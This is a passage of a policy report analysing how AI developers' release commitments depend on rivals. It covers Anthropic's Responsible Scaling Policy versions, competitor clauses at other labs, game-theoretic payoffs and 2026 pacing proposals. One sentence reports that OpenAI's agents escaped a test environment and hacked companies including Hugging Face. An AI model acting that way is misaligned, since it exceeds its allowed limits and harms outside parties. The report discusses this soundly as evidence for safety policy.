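A developer could avoid these problems by promising to do the same thing whatever its rivals do. Rivals can easily check a fixed promise, so they have more reason to believe it. But the promised action may turn out to be wrong once the facts are known.

In the example from the start of the report, A and B each choose whether to hold for six months. Each gets 3 points if both hold and −1 if both release, and each should hold if it thinks the other is more than 75 percent likely to do so. Suppose there is also a 10 percent chance that a third developer releases an equivalent model early. If A has made a fixed promise and B believes it, both hold. A then gets 3 points 90 percent of the time. The other 10 percent of the time it gets −4, because it suffers the harm and has given up the market by promising to hold. Its average is 2.3 points.

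A could add a clause that lets it release if the third developer does. A would then get −1 instead of −4 in that case, raising its average to 2.6. But if B suspects that A would stretch the clause to cover other situations more than a quarter of the time, B should release. A should then release too, and both get −1. The clause gains A 0.3 points if B still trusts A and loses A 3.3 if B does not, so A should add it only if the chance of losing B's trust is below about 8 percent.

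The answer changes if the third developer has a 50 percent chance of releasing early. The fixed promise is then worth −0.5 points and the clause is worth 1, so A should accept up to a 75 percent chance of losing B's trust. A firm promise seems better for a developer with one close rival, but a developer with many rivals needs an exception much more.

Fixed rules can cause problems even without a rival. Anthropic's first policy required new tests every three months, according to the version history on its website (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic missed one deadline by three days because its staff wanted to test the model better, and it later extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. OpenAI had a similar problem with GPT-2 when it kept to its published schedule after others had released larger models.

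Discretion lets a developer take account of what its rivals are about to do, but it also lets the developer justify what it already wanted to do. Rivals know this, so a promise to use good judgement gives them little reason to delay their own releases.

### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic has moved from fixed rules towards discretion. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set required safeguards for each level of model capability. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

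The first version allowed one exception for other developers' behaviour: Anthropic could envisage substantially loosening its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a rogue state or other clearly bad actor scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, when AI would help with defence. An ordinary commercial rival with weaker safeguards would not have qualified. Anthropic would act only in consultation with governments and would make its case public as far as possible.

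The second version, from October 2024, kept the main pledge. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) restates it as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. But a note in version 2 widened the exception. If any other frontier developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and its actions posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic might lower its own required safeguards because it would be adding little to the risk. If it did, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI, including its own models, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

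The first exception would have applied when a catastrophe was imminent and Anthropic's AI could help stop it, whereas the second could apply when a competitor was merely careless and Anthropic's restraint would achieve little. The second also dropped the requirement to consult governments first, although Anthropic still had to lobby a government.

On February 24, 2026, the day its staff began using Mythos, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which dropped the general promise to pause. Later versions divide the company's intentions into what it plans to do regardless of what others do, what it recommends for the whole industry but "cannot commit" to following alone, and a few promises in Appendix A that depend on competitors.

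The plans that do not depend on competitors are mostly about safeguards and openness. Anthropic will keep protections against helping people make chemical and biological weapons at least as robust as its existing ones. It will publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Once it reaches the threshold for automated research, it will log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for threats. Under the stricter recommendations for the industry, a developer at that threshold should be able to argue strongly that even a team backed by a leading state could not use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe.

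Anthropic then issued four smaller revisions. The last, version 3.4, took effect on July 8 and was still the version Zinner linked to on November 12. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* relays a report that Anthropic was considering a further update to preserve human control over the development of its models.

### What Appendix A requires

Appendix A of version 3.4 describes three situations.

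| Situation | Condition | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has developed or will imminently develop a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay development and deployment as needed, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | It has strong evidence that every competitor that has developed, or will soon develop, a highly capable frontier model can make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed these competitors' overall risk reduction for its own highly capable frontier models, as far as it can tell, and to delay as needed until it can |
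| General upleveling | It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a measure that reduces the main risks significantly better than its own, and it could do the same at comparable or lower effort or cost | To make a significant effort to match or exceed that standard, without necessarily delaying |

A "highly capable" model is one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold for automated research. So a model that was extremely dangerous only as a hacking tool would trigger neither of the first two promises, even if Anthropic were years ahead.

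The conditions also give Anthropic no duty under Appendix A to delay if even one competitor will soon have a highly capable model and cannot show that it is safe, because Anthropic is then neither clearly in the lead nor facing only careful competitors. The requirement that every such competitor be careful is hard to meet. If there are five and each has an independent 80 percent chance of meeting the standard, the chance that all five do is only 33 percent.

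Anthropic's two promises to delay cover even less when it is uncertain about its competitors. Suppose it thinks there is a 60 percent chance that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, a 15 percent chance that some will and all of them are careful, and a 25 percent chance that at least one is careless. There is then a 75 percent chance that Anthropic is in a situation one of the promises is meant for. But the first promise requires clear evidence, which a 60 percent chance hardly provides, and the second requires strong evidence, which a 15 percent chance does not, so neither applies. Anthropic acknowledges in the appendix that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in and will have to use its best judgement.

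This became a practical question in November 2026, when Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold for automated research. If that meant Anthropic was about to have a highly capable model, the first promise would depend on whether a competitor was close behind. If leading US companies are often only a few months apart, as Amodei believes, Anthropic could not have had clear evidence of a long lead, so the first promise probably did not bind it.

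Anthropic delayed its next training run anyway. Amodei described the company's steps as voluntary and unilateral, and since version 3.1 the policy has made explicit that Anthropic can pause in situations Appendix A does not cover. The delay shows that the company may be more careful than its promises require, but a rival reading the policy could not have counted on the delay.

Version 3.4 also has rules for decisions based on marginal risk. They apply if Anthropic finds that the industry's models together pose a high risk and goes ahead partly because its own models add little to that risk. Anthropic must explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how that comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

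The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally decide whether a risk report is adequate. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, must also explicitly approve the report. This guards against a hurried decision by two people, though the board and the trust would depend on the company for much of their information about rivals.

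### Clauses at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI's equivalent is its Preparedness Framework. The April 2025 version lets OpenAI adjust the safeguards it requires for a High or Critical capability, the framework's two danger levels, if another developer releases a system with that capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and it must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

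The biggest difference from Anthropic's current policy is what happens when a company can't find out what its rivals are doing. OpenAI must keep its normal safeguards in place unless it can confirm what a rival has done, while Appendix A lets Anthropic proceed unless it has clear or strong evidence about its rivals. Version 2 of Anthropic's policy was closer to OpenAI's approach in this respect.

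OpenAI's clause has a weakness, because its last condition ties the minimum to the least careful rival. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 90 percent of attempted misuse and a rival's stop 40 percent. OpenAI could lower its rate to 45 percent and still meet the condition that it stay more protective. The condition about overall risk should prevent such a large cut, but it depends on OpenAI's own assessment. If several companies had the same clause, one careless developer could lead all of them to weaken their safeguards to just above its own level.

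Google DeepMind's clause was broader and had fewer conditions. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company recommended its safeguards to the whole industry, saying they would protect society only if all relevant developers adopted similar ones. It added that its own adoption might depend on whether others did the same. The clause was candid, but it gave rivals almost nothing to rely on because it set no standard of evidence and did not say how much weaker the safeguards could become.

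Meta took rivals into account in its definition of danger instead of writing an exception. Its first Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025, reserved the most serious category for models that would uniquely enable someone to carry out one of the catastrophes it described. Meta would stop developing such a model until it could reduce the risk. But if a rival's model already enables the same catastrophe, Meta's dangerous model is no longer unique and can leave the category without changing, and without Meta having to invoke or announce an exception. A company that uses such a definition should at least publish what each model could do if no rival's model existed.

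### The dispute over conditional promises

Anthropic's main argument for version 3 is that catastrophic risk depends on all developers. If one paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the industry. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who told TIME that it did not make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". It also quotes an Anthropic board member, who described the new approach as more flexible than tying the company to the mast.

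Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and argued for the new version in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects to specific advance commitments more generally. He thinks the earlier strategy was a mistake and prefers that a company set public goals and report on its progress. The policy calls these goals a "forcing function", meaning they push different teams to do difficult work they might otherwise put off. The goals are supposed to be ambitious but achievable, and Anthropic publicly grades its own progress.

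Some evidence suggests that such goals can work. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its own safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it reached this goal on October 6, almost three months early. But Anthropic didn't have to give up a product or a lead over a rival to meet it, and a goal that required a company to hold back its best model for a year would be a much harder test.

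Kaplan's argument is strongest when a rival is close behind and would not respond to restraint. The pause he had in mind might then change the order in which companies reach a dangerous capability without changing the date much. The argument is weaker when a developer is well ahead, as Anthropic seems to have been at writing exploits in April, or when others are waiting to see what it does. Appendix A's promise about being in the lead addresses the case of a developer that is well ahead. Its second promise is about matching rivals' safeguards, so the appendix doesn't offer them a simple "we will wait if you wait" exchange.

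GovAI's assessment suggests that the wording matters beyond the company that writes it, because frameworks like Anthropic's have been a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. If regulators copy such a framework, a clause that one company wrote for its own competitive situation could become the standard for all companies. But a rule that companies quietly ignore would be a poor model for a law. GovAI also notes that procedural commitments, such as appointing an officer responsible for the policy, were present from the start, and they remain in version 3.4.

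Critics begin with the promises Anthropic dropped. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on GreaterWrong, asks whether the company broke its word and whether it had benefited from people who relied on that word. A commenter on Karnofsky's post recalled that in almost every conversation, Anthropic employees had called the policy an explicit commitment and said outsiders should hold the company to it. The commenter said Karnofsky was an exception and had been clear and consistent. Another replied that Karnofsky had written a report recommending "if-then commitments", which specify in advance what a company will do if its models reach a certain capability.

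This objection matters for rivals as well as for Anthropic's reputation. A conditional promise works only if others expect the company to keep it even when doing so hurts the company. Suppose B thought Anthropic's old pledge was 90 percent likely to hold. If the policy change leads B to think any later promise is only 70 percent likely to hold, then B should release in the example above. Rivals might also trust other companies' promises less, because those companies face the same pressures.

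Another criticism is that clauses about competitors give a company a reason to call its own marginal risk small. The note in version 2 had this conclusion built into its wording, since it gave the small increase in risk as the reason for lowering safeguards. Every developer in a close race can make the same argument about the others, so all of them can lower their safeguards together. Version 3.4 partly addresses this by requiring Anthropic to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms. That should keep the company from using a small added risk to hide a dangerous total, but it doesn't require the company to stop.

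In a broader complaint, which thezvi reprints, Nathan Calvin of Encode AI says that version 3 gives up any unilateral commitment to slow down or stop when Anthropic cannot offer enough assurance about risk. He also says Anthropic wrote a separate, weaker framework for legal compliance, with no binding provisions on models it uses only internally. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also from thezvi, contains a related prediction that companies will submit one document to satisfy the law and follow another. If so, a rival or regulator has to work out which document the company will actually follow.

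Amodei has made one promise that does not mention competitors. He wrote in November that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. But he did not say what test result or other evidence would convince him of that, and thezvi sees no reason to assume that the company would recognise such a situation in time. The promise may be sincere, but it gives outsiders no way to tell whether Anthropic has broken it.

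In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi describes flexibility as the new policy's basic principle and expects the text to have only some influence on what Anthropic does. Yet in his review of the August risk report, he thinks both Anthropic and OpenAI have so far made what seem like good decisions about what to release and when. He expects them to act on an obvious danger even when it falls outside their written thresholds, and to rewrite a threshold that a harmless model has crossed. He would still like companies to honour thresholds that seem mistaken, because a company in a hurry to release will easily find reasons to dismiss one.

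The critics seem right that version 3 makes few promises that would bind Anthropic in a close race. Anthropic also seems right that its earlier pledge would have been hard to keep in such a race, and a pledge that everyone expects a company to abandon does not reassure its rivals. But Anthropic could have dropped the general pledge without resolving every uncertainty about its competitors in its own favor. It could have kept its safeguards as the default and required confirmed evidence before lowering them, as OpenAI's clause does.

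### A model policy

The following policy is for a developer near the frontier with several close rivals. The periods and numbers are starting points. Some rules, or floors, apply whatever rivals do:

1. No model leaves the company until staff have tested it for the dangerous abilities named in the policy, both with its safeguards and after an attempt to remove them.
2. A model more capable than any the company has released goes first to restricted or hosted access. Its weights stay private for at least three months.
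3. The company never publishes the weights of a model that would give novices meaningful help in making weapons capable of killing thousands of people, even if a rival has done so.
4. Safeguards against such help on hosted models never become weaker than those on the company's previous model.

The policy has only four floors because a company is likely to rewrite rules that it finds too expensive to keep. The third may become expensive, and once a rival has published a model of this kind, keeping a similar one private may protect few people. But a second model can still be easier or cheaper to misuse than the first. The company can also limit its loss by continuing to sell access to its own model, while an exception would give every other developer a reason to make one.

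All other decisions can depend on rivals. The table lists the events that change what the company does.

| Event | Evidence required | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| A rival releases an equivalent hosted model | Tests by the company and by one independent organisation | The company may widen hosted access once its safeguards are at least as strong as the rival's |
| A rival publishes the weights of an equivalent | The same tests, repeated after removing both models' safeguards | The company may judge its own open release by the harm it would add, instead of the total harm it could do |
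| Reports suggest that a rival has an unreleased equivalent | Two sources that do not rely on each other | The company speeds up its safeguards and preparations, but lowers no requirement |
| A rival promises to hold an equivalent until a certain date | A public promise, and an outside check that the rival is keeping it | The company holds its own model until the same date, unless the rival breaks the promise |
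| Tests reveal a serious danger that the policy does not name | One credible result from anyone, inside or outside the company | Access stays restricted for up to 60 days while the board decides what to do |

The company can relax its policy only after a rival's release is confirmed, which avoids the circular rules described earlier. In the earlier example, where five developers each publish because they expect the others to, none could use that expectation as an excuse. Until one of them had published, each would have to justify the total harm its model could do.

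Requiring two tests also makes an accidental race less likely. If each test has a 2 percent chance a month of wrongly showing that a rival has released an equivalent model, and the errors are independent, both will be wrong in the same month 0.04 percent of the time. For two developers over a year, the chance of an accidental race falls from 38 percent to about 1 percent. Real tests share some methods, and therefore some errors, which is a reason to choose an outside organisation that uses its own methods.

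The company's head of safety can restrict access immediately, without anyone else's approval. The board can relax a requirement only if the chief executive proposes the change, and only after reading a written opinion from an outside reviewer who has seen the unredacted evidence. A mistaken restriction costs the company some revenue and delays useful work, but the company can correct that mistake within days, while it may be unable to correct a mistaken release.

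Before relaxing a requirement, the company publishes an account of the event that justifies the change, the tests that confirmed the event, and its estimates of the total and added risk. It can withhold details that would help attackers or rivals, but it has to say that it has done so and show those details to the reviewer. The reviewer then publishes an opinion on whether the redactions hide anything important. Anthropic's policy already requires something similar for risk reports on highly capable models when redactions keep readers from judging the conclusions for themselves.

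The board reviews the policy every six months, and also after any event in the table. Stricter rules take effect immediately, but weaker ones take effect after 90 days and do not apply to models the company has already trained. This prevents the company from changing a rule to allow a release it is about to make. A rival may well release an equivalent model during the 90 days, but the table already allows the company to respond to that without changing the policy. The wait therefore matters only in situations the table does not cover. In those, the company may lose customers for three months, or for as long as it takes to train its next model.

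## Changing what rivals will do: agreements and law

A developer can set its release policy in response to what rivals do, but it can also try to change what they do, by agreement or by example. A government can change it by law. Which approach works depends on why rivals are not already delaying their releases.

### Prisoner's dilemmas and assurance games

In a prisoner's dilemma, each developer does better by releasing early whatever the other does, although both would be better off if they both waited. In an assurance game, each developer prefers to wait if it is sure enough that the other will. The earlier example of developers A and B is a prisoner's dilemma if both put the harm of an early release at 2 points, and an assurance game if they both put it at 4.

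Trust alone can be enough to get developers to wait in an assurance game, but in a prisoner's dilemma a promise to wait changes nothing unless the developer who made it would lose something by breaking it.

Developers are similarly tempted to break agreements about when to release. Suppose two developers in Qi's model agree to release on date 2.40, the date each would choose if it had no rival. If both keep the agreement, each earns 0.36. If one releases just before that date, it earns 0.50 and the other earns 0.21. If they race instead, each earns 0.21.

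Developers meet again with every new model, which gives them a reason to keep agreements. If breaking an agreement leads to racing in every later round, a developer that breaks it gains 0.14 once and loses about 0.14 in each round after that. It should therefore keep the agreement if it values each round at least half as much as the one before. At Qi's discount rate, it values each round 0.79 times as much as the one before, so the agreement holds. The minimum ratio rises to 0.67 with three developers and 0.80 with five, so an agreement among five would narrowly fail.

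It would also fail between two developers if each believed there was a 40 percent chance that the current round was the last, since 0.79 × 0.6 is less than 0.5. A company that expects the next model to decide the contest has little reason to protect its reputation for later rounds.

Sometimes no agreement is possible because both sides prefer racing to pausing. The LessWrong post *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* describes this case, called deadlock. It happens when both sides think disaster is very unlikely and value winning more than they fear losing.

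### What makes waiting mutual

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) identifies five things that make a company more willing to cooperate on safety. One is trust, meaning its confidence that the other company will cooperate. The other four are payoffs. The table shows the effect of changing each payoff by one point in the version of the example where the harm is 4 points.

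| What changes | Name in the paper | How sure A must be that B will hold |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 75% |
| A earns 4 instead of 3 if both hold | Shared upside | 60% |
| A loses 3 instead of 4 if it holds and B releases | Low exposure | 67% |
| A earns 1 instead of 2 if it releases and B holds | Low advantage | 60% |
| A loses 2 instead of 1 if both release | Shared downside | 67% |

One measure can change several payoffs. A fine of 1 point on any release without safeguards lowers A's payoff from releasing whatever B does, and reduces how confident A must be that B will hold to 50 percent. In the prisoner's dilemma, where the harm is 2 points, a fine of 2 points turns the game into an assurance game with the same 50 percent threshold. If the fine is above 3 points, A should hold in either game even if it expects B to release.

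Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI, expected market forces, liability and regulation to do less to make AI safe than they do for other products. They reasoned that customers cannot easily judge how safe a model is, and that much of the harm falls on people who never bought it. They also pointed out that a company that visibly trusts a rival gives the rival a reason to trust it back, and that visible distrust has the opposite effect.

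Industries can police themselves, but it helps if someone can punish cheats. American nuclear operators run an institute that inspects plants and spreads good practice. Askell and colleagues note that it has a better reputation than a similar programme in the chemical industry, and suggest this may be because a government regulator monitors the nuclear scheme and can impose sanctions.

### When states would choose to pause

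*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to two states competing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all economically important work. Each state can pause, which makes its AI safe, or race, which improves its chance of winning but brings a 15 percent chance of disaster if it wins. If the states are equal and uncertainty about the technology is moderate, a state that races while the other pauses raises its chance of winning from 50 to 68 percent.

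The result depends mainly on how bad a disaster would be compared with the value of winning safely. The table applies their formulas to a winner-takes-all contest. In the last column, the leader would win 73 percent of the time if both states made the same choice.

| Cost of disaster (winning safely is worth 1) | Equal states | One state ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Both race | Both race |
| 1 | Both race or both pause | The leader pauses and the other races |
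| 3 | Both pause | Both pause |

The paper calls the four outcomes Preemption (both race), Trust (either both race or both pause), Subversion (only the leader pauses) and Safe Harmony (both pause). Diplomacy is most useful in Trust, where each state would pause if it were sure the other would too. Reassurance does not help in Subversion, because the trailing state races precisely when it knows the leader has paused. A leading developer that holds back its best model faces the same risk from a rival that wants to overtake it.

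The model has only two players, who choose once, and the race ends when one of them wins. It therefore fits a contest for superintelligence better than a series of product releases. Roussel and colleagues also argue that a pause is becoming more likely because states increasingly fear losing control of AI. Most of their evidence is surveys, open letters and summits from 2023 and 2024, which show growing concern but not what a government would give up. Two of the seven researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence.

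### The pacing proposals of 2026

American AI companies began to ask for help with this problem in the summer of 2026. On June 4 Anthropic called for a way to pause AI development worldwide. According to a summary by Fudan University, the company proposed that leading laboratories in several countries stop together, with checks on whether they had, and argued that one laboratory stopping alone would achieve much less. This proposal treats the race as an assurance game, in which each laboratory would be willing to stop if it were confident that the others would too.

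In July, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. thezvi stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they asked for the ability to slow down later, not a slowdown now, which let people with different views of the danger sign. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* that Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape its wording.

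That month OpenAI also disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two companies, including Hugging Face. In September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, cited this incident and AI's growing role in building its successors as reasons to slow down. He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
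2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step, admitting evaluators, without waiting for other companies. Elon Musk and Altman both said they agreed with Amodei, and Altman promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too (Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*). Altman's promise is some evidence that one company's example can change what another does, though admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than holding back a product.

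Amodei calls this effect a "race to the top". He says that when someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do this, those companies usually become much more interested in the practice. thezvi thinks this mostly does good. But in his review of the November essay, he worries that candidates may name a practice to show they fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead the other companies about what attracts recruits.

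Governments were less willing. President Trump rejected the slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Indian Express' *Let AI safety catch up* reports that he also said the dangers "won't happen". If he believes both, he is in the deadlock case, where assurances about China would not change his mind. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance.

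The two governments did take smaller steps, such as setting up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. He also writes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated industry-wide steps similar to his embedded evaluators. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes the companies' agreement with Trump as a commitment to police their own models. Such an agreement may build trust, but it does little to resolve a prisoner's dilemma unless a company that breaks it faces a penalty.

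On November 30 Amodei went further and proposed a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and measures to pace frontier AI development. He also announced that Anthropic had stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until its filters against misuse improved.

### Delays in release and delays in training

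Anthropic's hold on general release keeps finished models from the public, so it can prevent misuse now. In the same essay, Amodei announced a separate delay of at least six weeks to the company's next training run. This delay does not prevent misuse of finished models, but it may postpone the arrival of more dangerous ones.

The hold left existing products on the market, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic had released three weeks earlier. The hold protects people only until a rival offers equivalents of the withheld models with weaker safeguards.

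Rivals can easily see whether Anthropic keeps the hold, because a general release is public, but they cannot tell how much it is giving up without knowing how good the withheld models are. Anthropic also asks for nothing in return. In an assurance game, the hold may still encourage a rival to wait, but in a prisoner's dilemma the rival's best response is to release while Anthropic's models are off the market.

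The training delay probably postpones dangerous abilities by less than the length of the delay, because Anthropic's smaller-scale research and other companies' work continue in the meantime.

A delay repeated with every new model adds up to more than a single delay. Amodei wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model in their own AI research, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the effect of these waits using the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. In the forecast, a 60-day wait postpones superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37, less than the extra year or two Amodei had hoped pacing would gain. The effect is limited because researchers carry on with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

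In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and so probably requires an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and resume only if negotiations failed. This could work in an assurance game, where a costly signal builds trust, but it would be a mistake if China preferred to race whatever the United States did.

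Rules that slow development can bring releases forward. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests letting companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research. The public would then probably get a new model before the company's own researchers could use it. The proposal would also require companies to spend perhaps 70 percent of their computing power on serving outside customers. Both rules may reduce the danger of losing control of AI while giving criminals earlier or wider access to it.

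ChinaTalk argues that if American companies held every model for an extra six months before release, Chinese developers would have to learn from models about six months older, so the true American lead over China might stay the same or grow. But the best American models on sale would also be six months older. Chinese models might at first look nearly as good to customers, and the American companies would be under great pressure to end the delay.

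### Verification, antitrust law and self-interest

An agreement about research is hard to check, unlike one about release dates. In the repeated timing example, suppose inspectors catch only some violations and an undetected violation has no consequences. Two developers who value each round 0.79 times as much as the previous one should keep the agreement only if inspectors would catch at least 27 percent of violations.

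Amodei proposes embedding evaluators in AI companies, much as some bank regulators place supervisors inside banks. But thezvi reports that the companies have not given evaluators everything an employee would see, partly to protect trade secrets. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic's 14-day wait exempts safety research and that the company itself decides which research qualifies. The AI Futures Project suggests a partial remedy for this kind of problem, which is to require companies to publish the results and most of the code from the computing power they reserve for safety. Companies would then gain little by hiding other research there, because their competitors could use it too.

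Choosing what a limit on progress should measure is also hard. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree not to cross common limits until they can understand and monitor AI well enough. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Pachocki acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements made after the first stage of training.

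In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) consider a simple limit on pre-training perplexity useful but weaker than other ways to slow down. They add that companies could game it, for example by training a very capable model that never used the letter Z and so predicted ordinary text badly. The limit would also apply only to training, so a company that respected it could still release a dangerous model it already had.

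Antitrust law is another obstacle. It exists partly to stop competitors from agreeing to keep prices high, and an agreement to keep better products off the market could hurt customers in a similar way. Amodei acknowledges that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Askell and colleagues point out that companies can cooperate on safety while still competing on everything else. A shared safety test seems easier to defend than a shared release date, because any company that passes can release immediately.

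In Qi's model, each additional competitor makes developers release earlier, which suggests that a policy promoting competition could also make releases less safe. But the model leaves out the higher prices and concentrated power that might follow if leading developers excluded new rivals, so it does not justify letting them do so.

Critics also suspect the companies' motives. Tech Trenches points out that Amodei's November essay appeared eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, and that the shares rose about 7 percent that morning. Index funds had to buy them the same day, so the rise may have had little to do with the essay. A slowdown could also help companies that are already ahead by making it harder for others to catch up. Companies are more likely to keep promises that suit them, so an agreement that serves their interests can still be worth having, but their self-interest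 is a reason to have someone else choose the tests and decide who has passed.

### Minimum standards, waiting periods and taxes

A law can change every developer's payoffs at once, without requiring them to trust each other. Qi compares a minimum quality standard, a tax equal to the harm a model does, a compulsory waiting period and a voluntary agreement that developers keep. Qi's totals of social benefit again assume that both developers release at once. The last column gives corrected totals for the rules under which one developer would lead and the other follow.

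| Rule | Release date according to Qi | Qi's total | Corrected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.38 | −0.59 | 0.06 |
| Waiting period of 0.19 | 0.38, with a model finished at 0.19 | −1.14 | 0.06 |
| Tax equal to the harm | 0.78 | 0.11 | 0.41 |
| Agreement that both keep | 2.40 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Best minimum standard | 2.64 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The standard does best because neither developer can get ahead by releasing a worse model. Once both are allowed to release, they release at the same time. The tax makes an early release less profitable but doesn't remove the advantage of being first, so under both sets of totals it closes only about 54 percent of the gap between no rule and the best standard. An agreement that both developers keep does almost as well as the standard, but only if they can detect and punish cheating.

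A standard that is too low can do harm. If the law allowed release from date 0.62, both developers would release then, because half the market at once is worth slightly more than 30 percent of it later. The total would be −0.11, which is worse than with no rule, because two poor models would come out early instead of one. In this example, a standard that delays the first release helps only if it bars release until about 0.74.

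Qi argues that waiting periods backfire. Under such a rule, a developer must announce that its model is finished and then wait to release it, without improving it in the meantime. Qi argues that developers would announce earlier to keep their place in the race, so the public would get worse models on the same date. This argument depends on the ban on improving the model during the wait.

Even with the freeze, the result does not follow from Qi's equations. The wait postpones the leader's and the follower's earnings by the same amount, so it does not change whether leading or following is better. The first developer still announces at 0.38, and the public gets the same model slightly later.

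Qi expects a wait without a freeze to improve the models. But a developer could announce its model before it was ready, keep working on it, and release it on the date it had planned anyway. The wait would force a delay only if it were longer than the development time the developer would otherwise have chosen.

The model also leaves out the main reason for a waiting period, which is to give reviewers time to find dangers and defenders time to repair their systems. A sensible rule might stop the developer from making the language model more capable during the wait while still allowing new safeguards. If reviewers can also reject the language model, the waiting period becomes part of a minimum standard.

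China already requires companies to submit generative AI services for a security assessment before offering them to the public, and Qi says nobody yet knows whether this lowers the quality of the services. The European Union's AI Act is closer to a minimum standard, but delays in writing its technical standards show how hard it is to define one. A vague standard can work like a waiting period of unknown length. For dangerous abilities such as hacking, the standard should also include tests of how well the safeguards work, because a higher-quality model may be more dangerous.

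According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Amodei called in June 2026 for the government to block or reverse the release of frontier models that fail safety tests, as it can with cars, aircraft and drugs. The government can reverse a release only if the model is hosted rather than open-weight, so open models have to be tested before release.

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July by two members of Congress from different parties, would do less. It would require safety frameworks and reports on incidents and internal use, and give the government an emergency power to shut systems down. thezvi points out in *AI #179 Part 2* that it would not require companies to keep catastrophic risk below any particular level. It would also permanently stop states from passing their own rules, and its full licensing scheme would cover only companies with very large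 revenues and AI spending. A developer therefore could not assume the law would prevent a reckless rival from releasing first.

Liability, which makes companies pay for harm they cause through carelessness, works somewhat like Qi's tax. In his November essay, Amodei argued that complying with AI laws should not shield companies from liability, and that states should remain free to pass stricter rules. thezvi agrees, but thinks liability is not enough on its own. A company that could not pay for a catastrophe has too little reason to prevent one, and a court can act only after the harm has happened.

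National laws also leave out foreign rivals. If an American standard delayed a model by six months and a Chinese company published the weights of an equivalent after two, the last four months of the delay would prevent much less misuse. The United States could require foreign companies to pass the same tests before selling hosted access to Americans, but it could not recall weights already downloaded. For open weights, a standard therefore protects people for longer if the countries with developers near the frontier adopt it together.
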